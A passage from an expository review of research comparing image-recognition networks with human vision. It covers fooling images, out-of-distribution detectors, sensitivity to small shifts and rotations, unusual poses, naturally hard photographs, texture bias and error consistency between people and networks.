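Gupta and colleagues got weaker protection from retraining on 10,000 fooling images. The median for patterned images on AlexNet fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%, and the single-pixel search still reached 99.7% on ResNet-50 when allowed three times as many tries. The exception was the direct encoding on ResNet-50, where the median fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. They retrained only the last layer, so the networks could reweight existing features but not learn new ones. Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network, which may be why their result on ImageNet was much better.

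### Detectors for unfamiliar images

*Out-of-distribution detection* addresses the same problem without an extra class. A detector scores how familiar an input is and rejects it if the score falls below a threshold. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, separates *near* cases, which are unseen classes similar to the training classes, from *far* cases, which differ greatly in content. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the classes in the related CIFAR-100 collection are near and MNIST digits are far.

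Recent detectors work well on images that are very different from the familiar ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector built on a model trained with images and text. The usual measure is the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one, so 50% is guessing. With ImageNet as the familiar set, the detector scored 96.7% against pictures of textures and 84.2% against NINCO, a set of images from similar but unseen classes. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 18% of the textures and 61% of the NINCO pictures.

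Fooling images look more like textures than like near cases, but results on textures may be too encouraging because nobody designed the textures to get past a detector. *HALO* (2025) describes attacks that alter unfamiliar inputs until the detector passes them as familiar. In one set of experiments in *RODEO* (2025), attacks lowered the average score of an earlier detector, EXOE, from 86.5% to 0.3%, and that of RODEO's own method from 83.7% to 63.5%. Training detectors to withstand attacks helps considerably, but the loss is still large.

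Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, ran a test closer to fooling images. Adversarial attacks usually limit how much an image can change, but he set a minimum change instead. He started from correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs and used gradient steps to keep the network's original label. At the largest changes, ResNet-18, a convolutional network, kept every label with almost 100% confidence. Five human participants named the right object in only 8% of their judgements and chose "cannot tell" in 83%. These percentages are rough because so few people took part and they made only 12 judgements at that level.

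Borji set each detector to reject 5% of ordinary photographs. One detector based on confidence and another based on the raw scores rejected none of the altered images. A third, which measured how far the numbers in one of the network's late layers were from those typical of the training classes, rejected all of them. He then made his search keep that distance small too. The third detector now rejected none of the images, and at least 99% of them still kept their label.

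The third detector also differs from people in the opposite direction, rejecting all the images even at the smallest change, when participants still named 88% of them correctly. It was responding to traces of the search, which appear long before the object becomes unrecognisable.

These results partly answer the objection. A network's raw confidence is poor evidence of what it would do if it could decline to label an image, and when there is no attacker, detectors can often decline for it. But networks combined with detectors still accept and reject different images than people do, especially after a search for images that fool the combined system. The lack of an option to decline therefore explains only some of the difference in behaviour.

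### How large a region the network calls "cat"

A search that finds one fooling image gives no idea how many there are. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure the whole region. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class *c* as the set of all images that get more than a chosen confidence p₀:

PM = { x ∈ [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > p₀ }

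D is the number of pixel values, 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and p₀ was 0.9 in most experiments. To draw a sample, their program fills an image with random noise and follows the gradient that raises the probability of the class, moving any pixel value that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back inside. It stops once the confidence exceeds p₀. They collected up to a million samples per class.

They then estimated the number of dimensions over which the samples spread. One measure is the *participation ratio*:

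d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation along one is uncorrelated with variation along the others. If three of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, d = 3. If the three are instead 10, 1 and 1, d is only 1.4, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

Their other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. As dimensions increase, these distances become more alike. The chance that the second neighbour is more than 10% farther away than the first is 83% in two dimensions and 15% in 20. This method underestimates the dimension without an enormous number of samples, so for the networks it gives only a lower bound.

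For an ordinary convolutional network with 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs in a class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the figure was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs. The researchers found a similar gap for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, they concluded that the network confidently assigns to each class exponentially many images that people would not put there. They called this "exponential misalignment".

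#### The link to adversarial examples

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region spread over nearly every dimension comes close to every image. If the "cat" region almost fills the space, a photograph of a dog must lie near it, and a small change will move the photograph into that region.

They quantified this for a simplified region, a randomly placed d-dimensional ellipsoid. The expected squared distance between two random points in the space is D/6, which is 512 for CIFAR-10. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, which contribute (D − d)/6 to the squared distance between a random point and the ellipsoid, regardless of its size in the other directions. In their simulation, this squared distance fell from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with full dimension.

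The direction of this effect supports their argument, but the distance is still larger than in a real attack. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, while changing all 3,072 values by the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only 1.7. A region's dimension alone also doesn't determine how close it is, since a tiny ball in 3,072 dimensions has full dimension but is far from almost everything.

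Measurements on real networks are more persuasive. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension, which also lay farther from random images. Even in the most robust networks, the participation ratio, a measure of dimension, was about 250. This is a correlation, and training a network to resist attacks might change both quantities without one causing the other. The measurements of dimension and distance also overlap, because random noise spreads evenly over all 3,072 dimensions, and samples from a search that starts at noise and moves only a little will keep nearly all of that spread.

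An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), seems to point the other way. It estimated the dimension of high-confidence regions by checking whether random flat slices through image space met them. More accurate networks, and those more robust to corrupted data, had regions of *higher* dimension. The two studies' results may be compatible, because their methods differ and resisting corruption is different from resisting a deliberate attack. Still, the earlier results show that lower dimension doesn't always go with better recognition.

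#### Photographs as a stand-in for human judgement

The figures of 10 to 20 describe photographs of cats, while those for the network describe everything it accepts as a cat. To compare the two, Salvatore and colleagues have to use natural photographs as a stand-in for everything people would accept as a cat. But people also accept drawings, silhouettes, cats in false colours and photographs covered in visible grain, and the sample includes none of these.

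Suppose a photograph of a cat, 112 pixels square, sits in the middle of a frame of random noise, 224 pixels square. People would still call it a picture of a cat, whatever the noise. The noise has 112,896 values that can vary freely, so the set of such pictures has at least that many degrees of freedom, three quarters of the maximum. By that standard, people also accept exponentially many images as cats.

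The participation ratio changes less. If the photographs have a ratio of 20 and their pixels vary as much as the noise, the ratio for the whole set is about 320, or 16 times that of the photographs. ResNet-50's ratio is still about 400 times larger. The premise is false as a description of human categories, and the reported gap is too large, but correcting for noisy surroundings would not close the gap on this measure.

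The most direct evidence is that, for ordinary networks, the samples still look like noise when the confidence passes the threshold. The search finds such images for every class from random starting points, so the images a network would label "cat" include a vast number that look like static to people. This is strong evidence that the network's category boundaries differ from people's for images far from natural photographs, but it does not establish which features the network uses when the picture does contain a cat.

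## Small shifts, rotations and unusual poses

Adversarial and fooling images both come from searches over individual pixel values, and a camera would almost never produce one by accident. They therefore leave open whether networks and people see alike in ordinary conditions. Between 2017 and 2019, several research groups found failures that are harder to dismiss because they don't require a computed pattern of pixels. A convolutional network may change its answer when a photograph shifts by one pixel or tilts, or when a familiar object appears from an unusual angle. People cope with such changes every time they move their heads, so human performance is a natural standard, although the early studies mostly assumed it instead of measuring it.

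### How subsampling makes position matter

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, point out that the argument that an object's position should not affect a convolutional network's output ignores *subsampling*. The argument is that the network applies the same filter everywhere, so when an object moves three pixels to the right, the map of the filter's responses does too. Many networks average each map over all positions just before the final layer, and that average should not depend on where the object is. But to save computation, most networks keep only some of the values in a map, typically every second one in each direction, and they do this several times.

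Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example. Take a row of eight values, and treat it as a loop:

0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1

A pooling step replaces each value with the larger of itself and its right-hand neighbour:

0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1

Keeping every second value, starting with the first, leaves 0 1 0 1. If the original row moves by one place, the same step leaves 1 1 1 1, so the total rises from 2 to 4 although the input pattern is the same. A move of two places would leave the total unchanged, and each further round of subsampling doubles the distance needed. Azulay and Weiss give the combined subsampling factor for InceptionResNetV2, a large convolutional network, as 60. Its output is therefore sure to stay the same only for shifts that are multiples of 60 pixels both across and down, or one possible shift in 3,600.

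Signal engineers have long known that blurring before subsampling reduces this problem. In Zhang's example, each value in the second row becomes a weighted average of itself (half) and its two neighbours (a quarter each). Subsampling then leaves 0.5 1 0.5 1 before the shift and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 after it. The two results still differ, but both add up to 3.

### What a one-pixel shift does to real networks

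Azulay and Weiss tested six networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one procedure, they cut a square out of each photograph, resized it for the network, and compared the result with a copy shifted diagonally by one pixel. In others, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it in a larger frame, and either moved or enlarged it by one pixel. In each procedure, they applied the same change to every photograph and did not search for one that would cause errors.

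With the cropped squares, the top label changed for 5% to 14% of the photographs, depending on the network. With shrunken photographs moved within a black frame, it changed for 11% to 29%. The framed photographs are unlike the training pictures, so the cropped squares better indicate how often the label would change in ordinary use.

Azulay and Weiss did not test people. They judged for themselves that the two versions of each picture were indistinguishable, which is easy to believe of a one-pixel shift. But people might not always give the same label twice. Someone choosing from ImageNet's list might waver between two similar dog breeds even when shown an identical picture. For the network whose label changed most often, the probability of the original top class changed by about 9 percentage points on average, so some of the changed labels could have come from near ties.

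Training on randomly placed crops of each photograph should have taught the networks to ignore position. Azulay and Weiss argue that the networks learned this only for pictures framed the way photographers usually frame them. Almost all ImageNet photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the dog's face. To test this, they used features from a late layer of ResNet-50 to measure how closely each test photograph resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time, even with cropped squares.

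Subsampling explains how a tiny shift can affect the network's answer, and the photographers' habits explain why training corrects the problem for only some pictures. Neither explanation requires the network to rely on patterns that people cannot see. Azulay and Weiss also trained a small network without subsampling on CIFAR-10. Shifts had no effect on it, and it was about 80% accurate, similar to a network with subsampling. A convolutional network can therefore be completely unaffected by shifts, but leaving out subsampling requires too much computation to be practical for large images.

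### Partial repairs

Zhang added blurring to several standard networks, retrained them, and measured how often each network gave the same label to two differently shifted crops of one ImageNet photograph. For ResNet-50, this consistency rose from 89.2% to 91.3%, and accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 76.2% to 77.0%. Consistency rose more on CIFAR-10, from 88.1% to 98.1% for one network trained without shifted images.

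When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's ImageNet networks on shrunken photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. They explain this with another example, in which blurring and subsampling turn a single bright point into 0 4 4 0, or into 1 6 1 0 if the point starts one place to the left. Both rows add up to 8, but if the next unit passes on only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6. Blurring keeps the total the same only if the later operations are linear, and a network depends on nonlinear ones.

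*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes a way of choosing which values to keep so that shifting an image does not change the network's output at all. The tests used circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge of the picture reappear at the opposite edge, but when a real camera turns, new scenery comes into view.

*Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested newer networks with this more realistic kind of shift on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A random one-pixel shift changed ResNet-50's label for 5.5% of the photographs and changed the label from DINOv2, a large network with a newer, non-convolutional design, for 2.4%. When the researchers chose the most harmful one-pixel shift for each photograph, the figures rose to 13.6% and 6.6%. Even a network built to be completely unaffected by circular shifts changed its label for 2.7% of the photographs.

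The networks' internal representations were less stable than their labels. For each photograph, Shifman and Weiss found which of 1,300 others of the same class DINOv2 represented most similarly. The most harmful one-pixel shift changed this match for 38% of photographs. This is a severe test, since a person might not consistently choose the same closest match among 1,300 golf balls either. Shifman and Weiss also reduced the problem without retraining the network. A simple fixed rule selects part of the picture before the network processes it, so a shifted copy usually yields the same part. With this rule, the worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for only 1.3% of photographs, though accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points.

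### Rotations and shifts found by trial

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed larger changes and looked for the worst one. They rotated each picture by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to about 10% of its width or height. They tried 775 combinations per picture (31 angles, five horizontal positions and five vertical positions) and counted the network as correct only if it was right every time.

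| Test images | Accuracy, unaltered | One random change | Worst of 775 | Worst of 775, after training on random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% | 32.9% |

The failures persist even when rotation doesn't push any part of the picture out of the frame. Engstrom and colleagues put the ImageNet photographs on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cut off, and retrained the network on these pictures. Its worst-case accuracy was even lower, at 15.4%.

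The search needs no access to the network's gradients. Ten random tries per photograph reduced ImageNet accuracy to 47.8%, while 200 gradient steps reduced it only to 63.1%, about as much as a single random change did. The loss rises and falls so irregularly with the angle that a search that follows the gradient soon gets stuck. Training networks to resist pixel-level perturbations did not help much. An MNIST network trained this way got only 1.2% right in the worst case, far less than the ordinary network did. A rotation changes many pixel values by large amounts, so it falls well outside the limits that such training covers, even when people would call the two pictures alike.

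Training the ImageNet network on the worst of ten random changes to each picture raised its worst-case accuracy to 52.8%. Taking a majority vote over several slightly altered copies of the test picture brought the best result to 56%.

Engstrom and colleagues did not test people. Most people would surely recognise a photograph tilted by 30 degrees, but nobody has held them to the worst-case standard, under which a person would have to label 775 versions of each photograph and a single mistake would count as failure. The random changes are closer to ordinary viewing, and they reduced the ImageNet network's accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

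### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Turning an object, unlike tilting a photograph of it, can bring a different side into view. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) did this with detailed computer models of 30 objects found in or near traffic, such as a school bus, a park bench and a traffic light. They chose models that looked realistic and that Inception-v3 recognised well from common viewpoints, where it was right 83.2% of the time. They then placed each object at random angles, positions and distances. For the median object, Inception-v3 labelled only 3.09% of the resulting pictures correctly.

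Small turns were often enough to cause an error. Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network had labelled correctly, changed one angle at a time and recorded the smallest change that produced a wrong label. This was typically between 8 and 10 degrees, depending on the axis. AlexNet and ResNet-50 each mislabelled more than 99% of the images that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled, though they seldom gave the same wrong label.

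Retraining AlexNet on random poses of the 30 object models did little to help it recognise new objects. Its error fell from 99.7% to 6.7% on those models, but only from 99.8% to 89.2% on seven others from the same classes. The network had mostly learned what those particular objects look like from all sides, rather than how to recognise other objects of the same class in unusual poses.

There is no human score to compare with the 3.09%, because the main experiments did not test people. People would have failed on some of the random poses too, since the objects ranged from distant specks to close-ups that overflowed the frame. Alcorn and colleagues called labelling an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. They also filmed real objects, including an umbrella and a street sign, and found frames in which Inception-v3 mislabelled them from odd angles, so the problem is not confined to computer graphics.

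### People and newer models on the same pictures

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) made the missing comparison between people and networks in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 objects upright and rotated, without a background, and asked 24 people to choose between two labels for each picture. The wrong label was one that EfficientNet, a strong convolutional network, had rated as plausible. Half of the participants first saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150 milliseconds, with a flickering checkerboard after each picture. All participants later saw the pictures again with no time limit. Five other vision networks and several *vision-language models*, which take pictures and text as input and answer in words, chose between the same two labels.

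| Observer | Correct on rotated objects |
|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.9% |
| SWAG, the best of the five vision networks | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best vision-language model | 97.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. On upright objects the vision networks were almost perfect, so the rotation caused their errors. The test was somewhat biased against networks, since 45 of the 96 rotated pictures were chosen because EfficientNet had mislabelled them. On the other 51, SWAG's score rose to 82%, but people with unlimited time were still right nearly every time.

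When people saw the pictures only briefly, they did much worse on rotated objects, and their accuracy fell to about the level of the vision networks. The difference in overall accuracy is therefore one of degree, but Ollikka and colleagues found that even these people made mistakes on different pictures from the networks. People also need longer to recognize a tilted object. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) cites a 1985 experiment in which recognition time rose linearly with the angle from upright. The networks spend the same amount of computation on every picture, and the paper suggests that people do better because the brain processes a difficult image repeatedly. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the large improvement with longer viewing. If it is right, the networks lack a stage of human recognition, whatever patterns they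 use.

Recognition of unusual poses has improved since 2018. Inception-v3 failed on about 97% of Alcorn and colleagues' pictures, while EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random rotations in a later test by Ollikka and colleagues. The real improvement is probably smaller than the gap between these figures, because the earlier test also varied position and distance. Gemini 1.5 Flash came within about one percentage point of human performance, but the GPT-4 and Claude models in the same test did clearly worse on rotated objects than on upright ones.

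Work from 2026 suggests that recognising a rotated picture is no longer the main difficulty for vision-language models. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) reports that current models can recognise a rotated image but cannot reliably work out from the original how it would look upside down. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), 12 models detected with an average accuracy of 87.8% that an object had turned, but they estimated the angle poorly. On one of the angle tasks, a simple linear classifier applied to the models' internal representations did much better than the models' own answers, so the models contained some information about the angle that their answers did not reflect. Neither study tested whether the models can name objects in unusual poses. The more direct evidence on that is still the comparison by Ollikka and colleagues, which used models from 2024 and earlier.

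## Naturally hard photographs and the errors networks share with people

Networks fail when an experimenter shifts or rotates a picture or puts an object in an odd pose, but they also fail on some photographs that nobody has altered. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, gathered 7,500 of these into a test set called ImageNet-A. Accuracy on this set does not show whether people fail on the same pictures, so other researchers compared the errors of networks and people picture by picture.

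### Photographs selected by a network's mistakes

Hendrycks and colleagues picked 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, different enough that confusing two of them, such as a Persian cat and a candle, would be a serious mistake. They downloaded photographs that users of iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites had tagged with those classes, and gave them to two versions of ResNet-50. They deleted a photograph if either network labelled any of ten crops correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited each confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, to 15 photographs. Finally, graduate students picked out by hand clear pictures that showed only one class. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the networks' filter, 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated confusions, and the students kept 80.

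A newly trained ResNet-50 labelled 2.17% of the finished set correctly, whereas ordinary networks usually get at least 90% on standard ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The low score mostly reflects the selection, since the networks' filter had already discarded 89% of the dragonfly photographs. DenseNet-121's score of about 2% is more informative, because that network had no part in the selection. Natural photographs that fool one network therefore tend to fool others, much as adversarial examples do.

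The selection also raised the human score, because the students kept only pictures that were clear to them. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated an accuracy of about 90% for their own graduate students, who had memorised the list of classes. People would score poorly on a set built the opposite way, from pictures that networks label correctly and people do not. ImageNet-A shows that many photographs are easy for people and hard for networks, but not how common such photographs are.

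After looking through tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that the networks often relied on colour, texture or background. For instance, networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. A network labelled different frames of the same swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

Most remedies helped only a little. Training ResNet-50 on blended or partly covered pictures raised its accuracy to 7.3% at best, and first training it on about 14 million labelled images raised it to 11.4%. Changing the network's design helped more, with the best convolutional network reaching 22.4% and DeiT-base, a *vision transformer*, reaching 28.2%. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns how to combine information from all of them, instead of sliding small filters across it. These scores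 are from 2021 or earlier, so they don't show how well current systems perform.

A network trained on four fifths of ImageNet-A still classified less than 2% of the remaining photographs correctly. Unlike the patterned fooling images, these photographs evidently share no style that a network could learn to recognise.

### Household objects in unusual settings

Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet (2019) by varying the conditions of the photographs in advance, rather than selecting pictures that a network got wrong. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes how they crowd-sourced the photographs and controlled background, rotation and viewpoint. ObjectNet has 18,574 pictures in the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) puts the original drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ObjectNet at about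 40–45%.

This drop is better evidence about everyday failure than the scores on ImageNet-A, because no network was used to filter the pictures. Its cause is less certain. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that the networks had learned from pictures of single objects, while ObjectNet's photographs often show several. A network that labels the wrong object in a cluttered room may have recognised that object correctly. The paper therefore proposes testing networks on the isolated object as well.

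### Noise, blur and a cat with elephant skin

Image corruptions allow a more controlled test because an experimenter can increase one kind of damage step by step. The best-known set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption, including blur and simulated weather, to ImageNet's validation photographs. But most such sets don't include human answers, and people also make mistakes on badly damaged pictures.

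In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Robert Geirhos and other researchers in Tübingen compared how well people and three networks (ResNet-152, GoogLeNet and VGG-19) recognised images under twelve kinds of distortion, using 82,880 human trials. As the distortions grew stronger, the networks' accuracy fell faster than people's, and their errors became less and less like human ones. Training a network on one distortion made it very accurate on that distortion but helped little with others.

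The forerunner of that experiment, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), found that as noise increased, the networks gave more and more of their answers from just a few categories. The paper suggests that the networks may treat noise as part of the object's surface, while people see it as a layer in front of the picture.

Networks may rely on surface texture more than people do. Texture and shape normally occur together, so Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated them in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make images such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. ResNet-50 labelled the original cat photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence and the repainted one "Indian elephant" with 63.9%.

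The full experiment used 1,280 such images. People saw each for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 categories. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture and said there was no right or wrong answer.

| Observer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

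These percentages count only answers that matched one of the two cues. Many of the images were hard to recognise, and both people and networks often gave an answer that matched neither. Style transfer also uses a convolutional network to define texture, which may make the texture an especially strong cue for other networks. Still, the difference between 96% and 22% is too large to dismiss, and it bears directly on whether people and networks use the same features.

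The difference comes largely from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. It chose the shape 81% of the time. They also tested a version of ResNet-50 that could combine evidence only from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, ignoring their positions. Its top-5 accuracy was 70% on ordinary ImageNet but only 10% on the repainted pictures. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without learning shapes, and ordinary training does little to make it learn them.

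Except for blur, the network trained on repainted pictures also resisted every distortion better than the ordinary one, although it had never trained on any of them. But on ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues found that training with repainted pictures raised ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, so relying on texture cannot be the only reason that networks fail on those photographs.

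### Counting shared errors

A network that copes with noise as well as people do might still get different pictures wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) measured this in *Beyond accuracy* using *error consistency*, the degree to which two observers err on the same images beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong.

Suppose two observers each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They will therefore agree on right or wrong in 68% of trials by chance. Error consistency, written κ, measures how far they exceed that:

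κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two observers agree on 84 pictures, κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. They share 12 of the 20 errors each makes, compared with the four expected by chance. Unrelated errors give a κ of 0 and identical errors a κ of 1. A negative κ means the observers share fewer errors than expected by chance.

For the labelling contest in the opening section, this formula gives a κ of about 0.30 between the first annotator and GoogLeNet. Between the two annotators, κ was 0.22 to 0.25, depending on how the 25 errors they did not share were divided between them. The estimate for the annotators is rough, because it rests on only five shared errors and one annotator had practised very little. But these numbers give no sign that, on ordinary photographs, one person's errors resembled another person's more than they resembled the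 network's.

Less ordinary pictures gave a very different result. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared sixteen convolutional networks with the participants in the texture experiment. On the images with conflicting shape and texture, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. The values for line drawings were also close to zero. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made somewhat more human-like errors on silhouettes, but on line drawings and conflicting images they were no closer to people than AlexNet was.

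The networks agreed with one another more than people did. The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ considerably in design. Even CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops modelled on the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.711 with ResNet-50 and only 0.066 with people. This is evidence against the idea, raised earlier by the unusual poses, that networks lack only repeated processing. The evidence isn't decisive, because people saw the pictures too briefly to benefit much from such processing themselves.

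Error consistency tests whether observers see alike in the sense of making the same errors. Low consistency is good evidence that they use different strategies, but high consistency is weaker evidence that they use the same one. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, two sorting programs can produce the same list by different methods.

### What larger networks changed

These comparisons covered networks trained on about a million images. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared 52 networks, some trained on hundreds of millions of images, with 90 people. They used 17 sets of distorted or unusual pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, and noisy or blurred images. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a patterned mask, and again chose among 16 categories.

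| Network | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101) | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| CLIP | 400 million, with text | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

On average, Noisy Student, a convolutional network, was much more accurate than people, and the best vision transformer was slightly more accurate than people. So by 2021 it was no longer true that image networks in general cope with distortion worse than people do at a glance. People might have scored higher with more time, as they did with rotated objects. Some of the larger training sets may also have included pictures similar to the test pictures, such as greyscale ones.

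Their errors had changed much less. Noisy Student was almost twice as accurate as AlexNet, but its errors were hardly more like people's. According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), a review of this work, the best of the 52 networks reached only about half the error consistency found between two people.

This average combines two patterns. On sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred pictures and images with conflicting shape and texture, more accurate networks also made more human-like errors. On sketches, CLIP and SWSL were among the first networks whose errors were closer to people's than to those of standard networks. On the other twelve sets, which included noise, low contrast and rotation, more accurate networks did not make more human-like errors. Several kinds of network also classified images by shape rather than texture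 more often than standard convolutional networks did, though none did so as often as people. This tendency grew with the strength of adversarial training, and the networks with the strongest adversarial training showed it more than nearly all the others. Vision transformers showed it more than most standard convolutional networks.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks make similar errors because they learn the same *shortcuts*, patterns that predict the label in the training pictures but not elsewhere. They checked this by comparing the effect of a network's design with that of its training pictures. On line drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two different designs trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.68. For two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary photographs and one on repainted ones, it was only 0.10. On silhouettes the two values were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.67,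 so the training pictures don't fully explain the similarity. But they clearly matter a lot, so it is risky to treat the errors of ImageNet-trained networks as typical of all convolutional networks.

### Comparing errors at equal difficulty

Averages over many distortions have another weakness. A light blur may hardly trouble people while a moderate loss of contrast leaves them guessing, and the settings of the two distortions have no common unit. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put the pictures on one scale of difficulty for people. They reused the human answers from 2021 for 14 of the sets and treated each strength of each distortion as a separate condition. They converted every accuracy *a* into log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)), and scored each condition by its distance from undistorted pictures:

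Δ = (mean log-odds when distorted − mean log-odds when undistorted) / standard deviation when undistorted

On undistorted pictures, the mean log-odds were 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that lowers accuracy to 50% has log-odds of 0, so its score is −2.14 / 0.28, or about −7.6. The scores fell into four groups: conditions about as easy as undistorted pictures, moderately hard ones, very hard ones, and ones in which people could only guess. Xu and colleagues excluded the last group from their rankings because one can't learn about people's strategies from errors made by guessing.

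They then compared people with 31 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and models trained on pictures and text together, such as CLIP. Besides error consistency, they measured *misclassification agreement*, which is how often two observers chose the same wrong label for the pictures they both got wrong, again corrected for chance.

People and models were most alike in the wrong labels they chose for moderately hard pictures, where several models agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with one another. Some distortions must therefore make a picture look like the same wrong object to both. They agreed less about which pictures were hard. Even for mild distortions, error consistency was clearly lower between models and people than between two people.

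At this level of difficulty, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, although the transformers were usually more accurate on easy pictures. On very hard pictures, however, the transformers' errors were more human-like. The convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise, and they seldom chose the same wrong labels as people. Models trained on both pictures and text ranked high on human-likeness at both levels of difficulty. On the two measures combined, no model agreed with people nearly as closely as two people agreed with each other.

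Xu and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the convolutional networks' decline. Mild distortion leaves both shape and texture partly intact, so an observer who relies on shape and one who relies on texture can still give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. Heavy distortion may destroy one cue and leave the other, and then their answers diverge. If this is right, similar errors on mildly distorted pictures are poor evidence that people and networks use the same features. People may also rely more on texture when the shape becomes unclear, which would be another explanation for the resemblance.

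The ranking of the three groups may reflect differences in training as well as design. All the convolutional networks were trained on ImageNet alone, while the models trained on pictures and text used far more varied material. Xu and colleagues leave open how much each factor contributes.

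## The claim that networks use real patterns people cannot see

People can see the elephant-skin texture that a network may rely on, but in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks also rely on patterns people cannot see, and that doing so is not a mistake. These patterns occur in ordinary photographs and help to predict the labels of photographs the network was not trained on. A tiny change to a photograph can reverse them, which changes the network's answer.

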